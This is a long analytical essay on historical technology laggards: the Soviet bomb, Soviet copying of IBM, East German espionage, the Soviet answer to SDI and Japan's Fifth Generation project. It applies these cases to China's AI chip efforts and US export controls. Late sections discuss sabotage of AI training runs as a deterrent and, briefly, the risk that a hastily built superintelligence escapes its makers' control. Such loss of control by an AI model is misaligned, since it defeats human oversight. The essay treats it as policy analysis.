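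The same Soviet scientists developed the hydrogen bomb with less help. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an early American design, which it shared with one group of physicists but not with another that included Andrei Sakharov. The American design did not work, but Sakharov's own idea led to a successful test in 1953. The Soviet Union tested a more powerful two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American one. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists worked out that design themselves.

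Using stolen plans, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb. It took three years to match the two-stage bomb without such plans. This comparison makes independent research look more effective than it was, because by the 1950s the country already had reactors, plants and experienced staff. But it suggests that these resources mattered at least as much as stolen designs.

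American forecasters had underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build that industry. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that a secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years. In 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a test. Gordin finds that Groves was right that scarce uranium and damaged industry would slow the project. But Groves judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, and Stalin was willing to force it to put the bomb first. Forecasts of China's chip output could be too low for the same reason if Beijing ever gives AI that kind of priority, although its budgets so far don't suggest that it has.

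AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways. Prospectors found plenty of uranium once governments wanted it, but AI depends on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which have to be manufactured. A nuclear weapon also keeps most of its value when the other side builds a better one. The United States had only 56 nuclear weapons in 1948, and a much smaller Soviet arsenal could still deter an attack. But a language model that performs worse than its rivals at the same price soon loses its customers.

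### Soviet computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that differed widely in speed and price but could all run the same programs. Until then, customers who bought a bigger computer often had to rewrite their software. The Soviet Union had only one similar series, and its models were not fully compatible, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Soviet factories and ministries were introducing computers for planning and control, and increasingly needed common standards.

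The Soviet government decided to copy IBM, though sources disagree about when. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says a senior Soviet official leaked the decision about ten years earlier, while the official history dates it to December 1969. A CIA report says the project began in 1967 as a purely Soviet one, and that the final decision to follow IBM's pattern apparently came in 1969, when five allied countries joined.

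*How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to study the Soviet decision to borrow American computer models. In 1967 Soviet leaders accepted that their attempts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with the United States was still growing. They considered proposals from several departments and chose the American models, ignoring the alternatives that leading scientists proposed. Bodrova and Kalinov blame the decision on rivalry between departments and the leaders' failure to see how important computers were.

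The engineers copied the System/360's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that a program relies on. Soviet components were years behind, so the engineers couldn't reproduce IBM's circuits and designed their own to carry out the same instructions. This allowed the new machines to run software written for IBM's. Production began in 1972, and the bloc eventually made more than 15,000 of the machines, which it called the Unified System, or Ryad.

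The copying gave the Soviet bloc a common standard and a large stock of ready-made software. The computers were dated, but a factory could still use one to run its payroll. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable technological and economic importance.

The copies also arrived late. IBM had announced the System/370, the successor to the System/360, in 1970, two years before Ryad production began. The bloc then had to follow IBM's changes using weaker components. According to *RYAD*, few of the machines were completely compatible with IBM's, and they had a reputation for being unreliable. This is weak evidence because *RYAD* is a forum post.

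The policy also took money and engineers away from native designs. The best of these was the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer that went into production in 1968 and stayed there for almost two decades. Native work also continued on the Elbrus computers, largely for the military, but most civilian development now followed a plan that IBM had drawn up for its own customers and factories.

Soviet computing was already falling further behind before the government chose to copy foreign designs, and a domestic computer family would have needed better components too. Bodrova and Kalinov's evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that copying ruined Soviet computing. Copying probably made it harder for the Soviet Union to take the lead in computer design, but there is little sign that the country was about to do so.

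The closest equivalent in AI is Huawei's support for the programming style of Nvidia's CUDA, which makes existing software easier to move but ties part of Huawei's chip design to Nvidia's choices. China has avoided the Soviet mistake of standardizing the whole industry on one design, but as a result it has incompatible systems, the problem Soviet planners were trying to solve.

### East German espionage

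East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical information it received. The index survived the collapse of the state, and Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much the theft raised East German productivity. They found that, without the theft, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War.

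The index lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1968 to 1989. Officers tagged each one with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". In the working-paper version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the most common keywords to sort most of the items into 16 industries. About two-thirds of the sorted items concerned computers and electronics. The index names 2,968 sources, but half supplied four items or fewer.

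For each industry, the economists then compared the flow of stolen information with what happened to the productivity gap over the next three years. They measured total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, they estimated

change in gap = β × (information received ÷ industry's output) + other factors

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The other factors include each side's patents, the initial size of the gap, and lasting differences between industries. The estimated β was negative, meaning that the gap narrowed more, or widened less, where spies delivered more. When the flow of information was one standard deviation higher, the log gap shrank by 6.9 percentage points over three years.

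This correlation could be misleading. If the spies concentrated on industries where West Germany was pulling ahead, for example, their work would look less useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. These departures reduced the flow of information for reasons that probably had little to do with the industry's prospects. This method gave an estimate more than twice as large, although the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

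The size of the total effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2017 version, West German productivity was 189% higher than East German productivity in 1989, and the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would therefore have been only about 2% lower, compared with 13.3% in the published study. A commentary by the think tank ITIF (2020) cites another 2017 version that gives 10.3%. All three versions find a benefit, but estimates that vary this much depend heavily on the method of calculation.

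Electronics benefited most from the stolen information, but even there East Germany remained far behind. According to the 2017 version, West German productivity in the industry was about 5.2 times East Germany's in 1989, and would have been 6.6 times as high without the stolen information. In 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the intelligence service for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Agents delivered material on it in 1988, and the company produced samples that year, but East Germany never mass-produced the chip.

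A few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. The effect was also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level, probably because their engineers could make better use of what they received. China's leading laboratories are only months behind, so China could probably do more with stolen methods than a country with no advanced AI industry.

The 2017 paper also finds that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. This fits the historian Kristie Macrakis's argument that the programme failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and because stealing technology drew resources away from creating it. But patents are an imperfect measure of research. A company that copies a stolen process has little to patent, so its applications may fall even if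 its engineers do as much work as before.

Glitz and Meyersson accept that research suffered but still consider East Germany's spying programme a success. The version of their paper ITIF cites estimates that the programme cost €11 million and brought in €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. The €11 million presumably covers little more than running the spies. The cost would be much higher if it included the engineers who adapted the stolen technology and the research that East Germany gave up.

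East Germany had few legal ways to get the technology it wanted because Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Chinese AI developers can read published papers, download open models and hire people who have worked in the United States. Theft would therefore add less to what they already know, except where American laboratories publish almost nothing. Distillation is a closer parallel, since it is cheap and continuous, and the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University worried that it would displace original work in much the same way.

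### The Soviet response to Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop defences, some of them based in space, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. People who credit SDI with ending the Cold War argue that the Soviet Union couldn't afford to compete. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tests this claim against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

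Moscow at first imitated the American programme. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons, to provide the technical basis for a full missile defence by 1995. Most of the projects already existed, and the defence industry used the American programme to win money and support for them. The space-weapons programme even included the Mir space station and almost every other Soviet satellite and launcher.

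Soviet engineers started work on a space laser weapon called Skif in 1976, but by 1984 they still had no laser suitable for use in space. In 1985 the government ordered them to launch a spacecraft the following year anyway, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. It launched in May 1987, after officials had cancelled most of the experiments to avoid upsetting arms talks. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

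By then Soviet planners had turned to ways of defeating the American system. In October 1986, two days after a summit in Reykjavik, the leadership asked for proposals, and in July 1987 the military and the defence industry presented two programmes of countermeasures. Some of these would have made missiles harder to hit:

- **Faster engines** would shorten the few minutes in which a rising missile is easiest to attack.
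- **Rotation** would spread a laser's heat around the missile's body. A laser that heated one side would have to heat the whole circumference instead, which takes about three times as long.
- **Extra second stages** would turn one target into several. The plan for the largest missile gave it eight, so 300 missiles would present 2,400 targets early in their flight.
- **Decoys and manoeuvrable warheads** would make the later part of the flight harder to defend against.

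Other projects aimed to destroy the American satellites directly. Most of the countermeasures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. If the United States had to double its spending to cope with a change that cost the Soviet Union a tenth as much, an arms race would have favoured the Soviet Union, even though it was poorer.

The Soviet Union never carried out most of its planned responses to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The missile countermeasures were contingency plans for a defence that the United States didn't build. Three projects had reached flight tests by 1990, and one of them, an anti-satellite system, was in service from 1991 to 1993. The plans mainly gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles without first getting limits on SDI. They cost little, and Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the response to it substantially increased the burden on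 the Soviet economy.

His evidence comes largely from one official's collection, so other records could change the details, but it is still much better than the later recollections of people who wanted credit for the outcome. The case is weaker as proof that cheap countermeasures work, because they were never tested against a real defence. The American programme also had its own technical problems and might have failed whatever its rival did, which would make the rival's response look wiser than it was.

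This case is also a poor guide to cheaper AI. The Soviet planners found a cheaper way to defeat a missile shield, not to build one, and that was enough because they only needed their missiles to get through. Sabotaging a rival's models doesn't help a country that wants AI to run its own factories. The parallel would be closer in areas such as cyber-attack and defence, where one side's gain depends on the other side's failure.

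### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan in the early 1980s was strong in electronics but followed the United States in computer design. Fujitsu and Hitachi made good computers that ran IBM's software. In June 1982 the FBI arrested people working for Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric who had tried to buy IBM's secrets. Two months earlier, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had opened a research institute to develop a completely different kind of computer.

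The ministry called this the fifth generation, after four earlier ones that had differed mainly in their components. The new computers would reason with facts and rules. For example, if a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chika's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can conclude that Aiko is Chika's grandparent. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. The designers expected that a computer could understand language and give expert advice if it made inferences fast enough. Since many rules can be tried at once, they planned to divide the work among hundreds of processors.

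Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, when existing computers managed at most about 100,000. It lasted about ten years and cost around 55 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. Researchers from Japan's main computer companies worked together at the project's institute, which was unusual for competitors.

The institute and its partners met part of the goal. They built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reached more than 100 million inferences a second. They also produced an operating system, a programming language for parallel logic, and experimental programs for legal reasoning and protein analysis. But the machines couldn't hold a natural conversation or do most of the other things that had attracted attention in 1982. No company turned them into a successful product, and in 1992 the institute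 offered its software free to anyone who wanted it.

Ordinary computers had improved too quickly. Suppose that a specialised processor is ten times as fast as an ordinary one at logical inference, but its design stays the same while ordinary processors improve by 50% a year. The advantage disappears after

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7 years

A ten-year project could build exactly what it had planned and still be too late. Ordinary chips sold in huge numbers, which paid for constant improvement, while the machines built to run logic programs had almost no customers. Programmers also found better ways to run these programs on standard workstations.

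The planners had also bet on the wrong kind of AI. A logic program needs people to write down its facts and rules, and nobody could write enough to cover everyday language. Methods that learn from data eventually did much better. These methods also run on many processors at once, so the planners were right that AI would need parallel hardware.

The failure did Japan little harm. Its companies kept making IBM-compatible computers and memory chips throughout the decade, so the country didn't lose its existing position. Japan also gained researchers with experience of parallel computing.

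The project is the closest precedent for China's work on photonic and neuromorphic chips, which also have few customers and compete with ordinary chips that keep improving. But Japanese companies could buy or make the best ordinary chips. Chinese companies often can't, so a Chinese alternative only has to beat the chips that China can get. If those improve by 20% a year instead of 50%, a tenfold advantage lasts almost 13 years instead of less than six. Export controls therefore give an unusual Chinese design more time to mature, although they don't help make it work.

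### Why weapons are hard to copy and model weights are not

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that a rising power can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader's weapons, because modern weapons are so much more complex. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that it can. Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's battleships before the First World War with China's stealth fighters. Germany's first battleship to rival Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service only about three years after it. China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite decades of effort and a great deal of espionage. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 about twelve years later.

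Small errors are part of the explanation. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli point out that a tiny imperfection can cause a modern aircraft to fail or make it visible to an enemy. Suppose a copier gets each critical detail right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the weapon. With 100 such details, the copy works 90% of the time. With 1,000 it works 37% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. In practice, engineers test their copies and correct the mistakes, but this takes much of the development work that copying was supposed to save.

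Chipmaking fits this argument well, as the difficulties with China's prototype EUV machine show. Someone with the complete drawings for such a machine would still need suppliers who could make the mirrors.

The mechanism that makes a stealth fighter hard to copy does not apply to model weights, because a computer can copy them perfectly. A thief can check that every number in the file matches the original, but no one can check a copied jet engine so completely. A model also tolerates small errors in its weights, which is why developers can compress them to 4 bits each.

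Like weights, IBM's software was an exception because it could be copied exactly. The Soviet bloc copied it and gained thousands of useful programs, but it still had to build the computers to run them, and those remained years behind. Stolen weights would put China in a similar position, with an American model and too few good chips. The exception also covers only the finished model, because the chips, networks and experienced staff that produced it are a complex system of the kind Gilli and Gilli describe.

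### What several cases support

These five cases are well known because they were dramatic or well documented, so they are a poor sample of how laggards usually fare. Suppose that 100 laggards try a long shot and five succeed. If people remember only those five and the five most spectacular failures, long shots appear to work half the time. Laggards that give up are remembered even less. Germany's wartime bomb project, which employed perhaps 1,000 people in all, is famous mainly because the Americans feared it. Four of the five cases also come from the Soviet bloc, where planners could ignore customers and move workers at will, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

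In more than one case, stolen information helped most where the recipients already knew a lot. Soviet physicists could use Fuchs's reports because they had been working on the same problems, and East German industries gained more from stolen information when they were closer to the Western level. By that standard, Chinese laboratories are well placed to benefit from American secrets.

Countries that were behind struggled more with production than with a lack of ideas. A shortage of uranium and plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb, the Ryad computers suffered from poor components, and East Germany had information on the one-megabit chip but couldn't manufacture it in quantity. China's shortage of advanced chips and memory is a similar problem, so there is reason to doubt that theft or distillation alone could close the gap.

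Governments also tended to spread their effort over several methods. The Soviet Union worked on both plutonium and enriched uranium for its first bomb. Later, it funded both imitations of SDI and countermeasures against it for a time. Japan's government backed logic machines while Japanese companies kept copying IBM. China's current approach is closer to this than to the all-or-nothing gamble that some theories of races predict for a side that is far behind.

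The cases provide the least evidence on whether a radically different technology can overtake an established one. Only the Fifth Generation project tried that. The Soviet countermeasures relied mostly on proven missiles, and even the Sunway TaihuLight, the usual example of Chinese success under export controls, used an established line of processors. One failure is not enough to estimate the odds that China's more unusual chips and algorithms will succeed.

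## Whether pressure from the leader speeds up the alternatives

China now has its own AI chips, more efficient algorithms and experience in copying American models. It might have developed these without any pressure from the United States. Nobody can observe what China would have done if it had been free to buy any chip it wanted, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the dates of Chinese programmes, studies of export controls, and Beijing's reaction when Washington relaxed the rules.

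### What China had already started

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. CNAS (2026) cites Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, and the tens of billions of dollars that state funds have since put into chipmaking. Other efforts also began before the main controls.

| Area | Under way before October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Made in China 2025 and the first state chip funds | A third national chip fund, from May 2024 |
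| AI processors | Huawei's Ascend, with software from 2018 | DeepSeek rewrites its core code for Ascend |
| Memory | CXMT makes ordinary memory chips | CXMT starts making high-bandwidth memory |
| Stacked chips | YMTC bonds layers of silicon in its memory chips | China's share of sales at Besi, which makes bonding machines, rises from 27% to 45% during 2025 |
| Brain-inspired AI | The Tianjic chip and the China Brain Project | SpikingBrain trains on Chinese chips |

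Neither the October 2022 controls nor the American spending boom, most of which came later, started these efforts. But the efforts have since become larger and more urgent, most clearly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, and SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's capacity to grow twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028. But South Korean manufacturers, which haven't been cut off from anything, have also expanded because AI companies everywhere want more HBM.

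Counting from October 2022 also leaves out earlier American pressure. Washington stopped Intel from supplying four Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, and it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Some of what looks like China's independent ambition may therefore be a response to that pressure.

Long trends also leave the cause unclear. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces scientific phrases in Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers used them in papers. An increase in self-reliance by that measure could come from American restrictions or from the growth of Chinese science.

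### What studies of export controls have found

A better method is to compare companies that the controls affected with similar ones that they didn't. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, does this for both American suppliers and their Chinese customers. It matches the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on American control lists with a database of suppliers and customers.

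American suppliers became 50 to 75% more likely to drop other Chinese customers after Washington listed one of their Chinese customers, and they formed 60 to 68% fewer new relationships in China. They did not find replacements elsewhere within three years. The 156 affected suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

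The listed Chinese companies replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. Foreign companies that already supplied them also earned more. For example, Chinese chipmakers bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those sales as well.

This is good evidence that controls redirect orders to Chinese suppliers, but weak evidence about their technology, because the economists counted supplier relationships and didn't measure what the new suppliers could make. A company that replaces Nvidia with Huawei has the same number of suppliers but less computing power.

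Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured innovation directly in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. They studied a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 after a review. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported goods from the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported goods only from the 18 dropped categories.

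| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of those goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded even more strongly, with a 361% rise in their patent applications in the restricted technologies. The base was probably low, since the share of suppliers with any such application rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Among the importers, the response came mainly from firms not owned by the state, which suggests that companies that lose a supplier have their own reasons to do research, regardless of what the government wants.

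The 18 dropped categories are an imperfect comparison. Officials chose them partly because they mattered less to the military or because China could buy them elsewhere, and Beijing may already have been favouring the industries that used the other 59. The economists also compared more closely matched firms, which reduces this worry. A larger problem is that the 2007 rule was much narrower than today's controls, which restrict chips, memory and chipmaking machines together, and more research helps less when researchers also lack the machines to make what they design.

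Controls can also weaken the incentive to innovate. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields, compared with other fields. It also found that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States.

Together, the studies support the claim that denial makes Chinese companies try harder and buy more from one another, but they don't show that the extra effort makes up for what the companies lost.

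### Separating American spending from American denial

The effects of chip export controls are hard to separate from those of American spending on compute, because American strategists intend the two to work together. CSIS describes export controls as one half of a strategy whose other half is to expand American compute. One way to separate the effects is to look at developers that must compete with American spending but can buy any chip they can afford.

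The French AI company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, several months before DeepSeek's V2, and has continued to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and IBM, which have no trouble obtaining chips, also build hybrid models that save computation. So developers look for algorithms that need less computation even without export controls, and Chinese developers would have done so too. The controls probably affected which methods they pursued, since DeepSeek's work on reducing cache size and coping with slow links between chips suits the hardware China can get.

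American spending alone would give a Chinese company reason to buy fewer or older Nvidia chips, but little reason to spend months adapting its software to a weaker domestic chip. The comparison with France suggests that being denied American chips explains more of China's effort in chips than in algorithms, though the comparison is rough because France is much smaller and lacks China's industrial ambitions.

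American spending also helps China in some ways. It pays for the models that Chinese laboratories distil and for experiments that show everyone which methods work.

### What happened when Washington relaxed the rules

Selling China better American chips should have weakened its effort to make its own, if denial were all that sustained that effort. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that exports at the maximum the rule allowed would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level.

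Only about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China in the following eleven months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the small number of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This counts against the idea that Washington could restore China's dependence by selling it good chips. American licence conditions and hopes of getting a better chip may explain part of the shortfall, but a government that has lost its supply once has good reason not to rely on it again. Past controls may therefore have caused a change that relaxing them doesn't reverse. If so, much of the damage Nvidia warns about has already happened, and further tightening would add less to it.

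Chinese companies are more willing than their government to use American chips, as the scale of smuggling and foreign rental shows. New restrictions can still change what they buy. After Nvidia's H200 shipments stopped, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look futile. But Tao also quotes another expert, Xiang Ligang, who accepted that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

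### The dispute over tighter controls

Supporters of tight controls generally accept that China wants to be self-reliant, but deny that American sales would change this. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* argues that China already has the motive to catch up, and that American sales of chips and chipmaking machines would give it the means. McGuire, cited earlier, adds that China is far from succeeding. Even on very aggressive assumptions, he expects Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, to fall from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

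EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Jensen Huang's argument that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Sales there would pay for Huawei's next chips, and each programmer who learned Huawei's software would make it more useful to others. In his Senate testimony, Huang said America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, though he also wants the United States to get the best chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else.

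Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China. Some supporters of tight controls have commercial interests too. Anthropic, for example, competes with Chinese open-weight models.

Lost revenue matters to both arguments. Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, argued against controls in a published exchange. The reply, CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, accepts that controls reduce American profits but argues that the relative position of the two countries' firms matters more. On this view, the main danger is that foreign companies take the sales American ones give up. That is a reason to persuade allies to adopt the same controls, and the ASML example supports doing so.

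Both sides could be right about different periods. Chinese chips supply about a third of the compute that Chinese companies use. Suppose, for illustration, that China gets one unit of new compute a year from its own factories and two from American chips, and that both amounts would grow by 50% a year. Perfect controls remove the two units at once but raise the growth of domestic production to 80% a year. China's annual supply then returns to its original path after

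ln 3 ÷ ln (1.8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6 years

If the controls led domestic production to double every year, the recovery would take just under four years. In either case, China would have less compute until it recovers and more afterwards.

Recursive self-improvement therefore matters a great deal to the dispute. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds ask whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. Someone who expects a decisive change within two years should favour tight controls even if they hasten China's self-reliance, but there is much more reason to worry about a strong Chinese chip industry if one expects gradual progress over twenty years.

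Congress is leaning towards tighter controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that the door to China "must be slammed shut". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk to increase Nvidia's profits.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

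Goujon and Reynolds estimated how two American policies would change the compute gap, which they measure as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, President Donald Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the US government restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the gap from 6 to 12 in 2027.

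The lags in this table are not Rhodium's. They come from the simple calculation used in earlier sections.

| | Transactional: gap | Lag | Enforcement: gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 11 months | 12 to 1 | 14 months |
| 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5 to 1 | 9 months | 17 to 1 | 15 months |
| 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3 to 1 | 6 months | 5 to 1 | 9 months |

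The 2027 figure for enforcement is plausible. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents without its rented and smuggled chips, and the rest of the world would have nearly 14 times as many. In practice, smuggled chips already in China would keep working. Withdrawing the H200 licences would also change little at the current rate of sales, because 40,000 H200s are about 1.4% of the compute available to Chinese companies.

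A more important assumption is that Chinese production doesn't depend on American policy. The scenarios combine each policy with either weak or strong production, but Huang argues that the policy helps determine which one occurs. If he is completely right, enforcement leads to strong production and a transactional policy leads to weak production, and the gap in 2030 is 5 to 1 under both. If enforcement raises Chinese production by less than that, the 2030 gap is wider under enforcement than under a transactional policy. The 2027 gap is wider under enforcement in either case.

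On Rhodium's numbers, the risk of speeding up Chinese self-reliance is a weak argument against tight controls before 2030. It becomes stronger afterwards, because strong Chinese production would keep growing and Washington would have less to withhold. The comparison also assumes that "strong" production means about the same thing in both scenarios, so the result could change if enforcement pushed production above Rhodium's optimistic case.

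The definition of the gap may also favour one policy. Chips that a Chinese company rents in an American data centre could count toward both countries' totals. Washington could also cut off access to them more easily than to chips in China, so a 5 to 1 gap under the transactional policy would give the United States more leverage than the same gap under enforcement.

Rhodium Group thinks neither scenario is the most likely outcome. It expects the United States not to commit fully to either policy, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House. Beijing would meanwhile continue to pursue self-reliance. Both scenarios also require Washington to prevent smuggling and unregulated remote access, which it has so far failed to do.

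### How closing one route affects the others

When Washington closes one source of compute, the others become more valuable. A smuggled shipment of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 3.6% to the 2.8 million that Chinese companies can use now. If the companies lost half of that compute, the same shipment would add 7%, and a smuggler could expect a higher price for it. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres therefore gives Chinese companies more reason to smuggle, to rent inside the United States while that remains legal, and to buy from Huawei.

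However, some routes become less valuable. Stolen model weights, for example, are less useful to a country with fewer chips to run them on.

Defences at American laboratories also redirect Chinese efforts to obtain their technology. If companies block distillation, Chinese developers have more reason to try to steal the weights. If the weights are well guarded, spies may turn to know-how or to contractors with weaker security. A company that keeps its best model private prevents distillation of that model completely but makes the weights more attractive to a thief. Closing every route would avoid this problem, but each additional defence slows honest researchers and customers.

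China can also respond outside AI. On 17 November its Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed the rule on remote access. The statement, as Tao reports it, named no countermeasure, but Beijing has credible ones. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts, and suspended them about a month later as part of a trade truce.

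Retaliation of this kind could slow the American buildout. If it cut American compute by a fifth, a 12 to 1 gap would fall to 9.6 to 1. By the same simple calculation, China's lag would shrink by only about a month. The threat to carmakers, arms manufacturers and other industries with no stake in the AI race matters more, because those industries would press Washington to compromise.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

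A rival that can't catch up might try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

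The argument starts from the danger that one country could use superintelligent AI to dominate all the others. Its rivals would try to prevent this. They could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs through covert cyber-attacks and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Since each country knows this, none should make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in this situation and want governments to make it more stable. They suggest that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, and build large data centres away from cities.

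The laggard could use sabotage to try to defeat the leader's project without matching it, much as the Soviet Union used cheap countermeasures against American missile defence. But the threat of sabotage may not deter a rival as nuclear weapons do. Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that everyone can see, while progress in AI is gradual, so a country might not know that its rival had crossed a dangerous threshold until it was too late. The rival could also keep copies of its model weights in many places and resume work after an attack.

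The threat works only if the laggard detects the project in time, can stop it and is willing to risk war. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, all three are met only about 34% of the time. Better laboratory security would reduce the first two chances. Protecting models well against theft also protects them against sabotage, which would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on.

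A frightened government could also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attack it. But if China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and stay close behind, it has little reason to risk war over the next American model. A Chinese threat to attack would become believable mainly if Beijing thought it was about to fall permanently behind.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

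Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The more decisive that advantage, the worse three dangers become. If rival governments also believe in it, they have reason to attack before the leader finishes. A system that powerful would also be hard for its own makers to control, especially if they built it in a hurry. And a government or company that did control it could use it against democracy at home.

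Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. These illustrative numbers show how it works:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 8 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is more than 60%. Inspections that raised each side's confidence above that level would be enough to stop the race.

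The conclusion depends on valuing a solo win at 8. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. People who think a careful developer could control superintelligence, and that their own government would use it well, will choose a number like 12. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most convincing to readers who already doubt that anyone could control such a system. China's limited interest in an AGI sprint should make restraint look safer to American officials, but only if they can verify that China has no hidden programme.

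### Slowing down while China is held back

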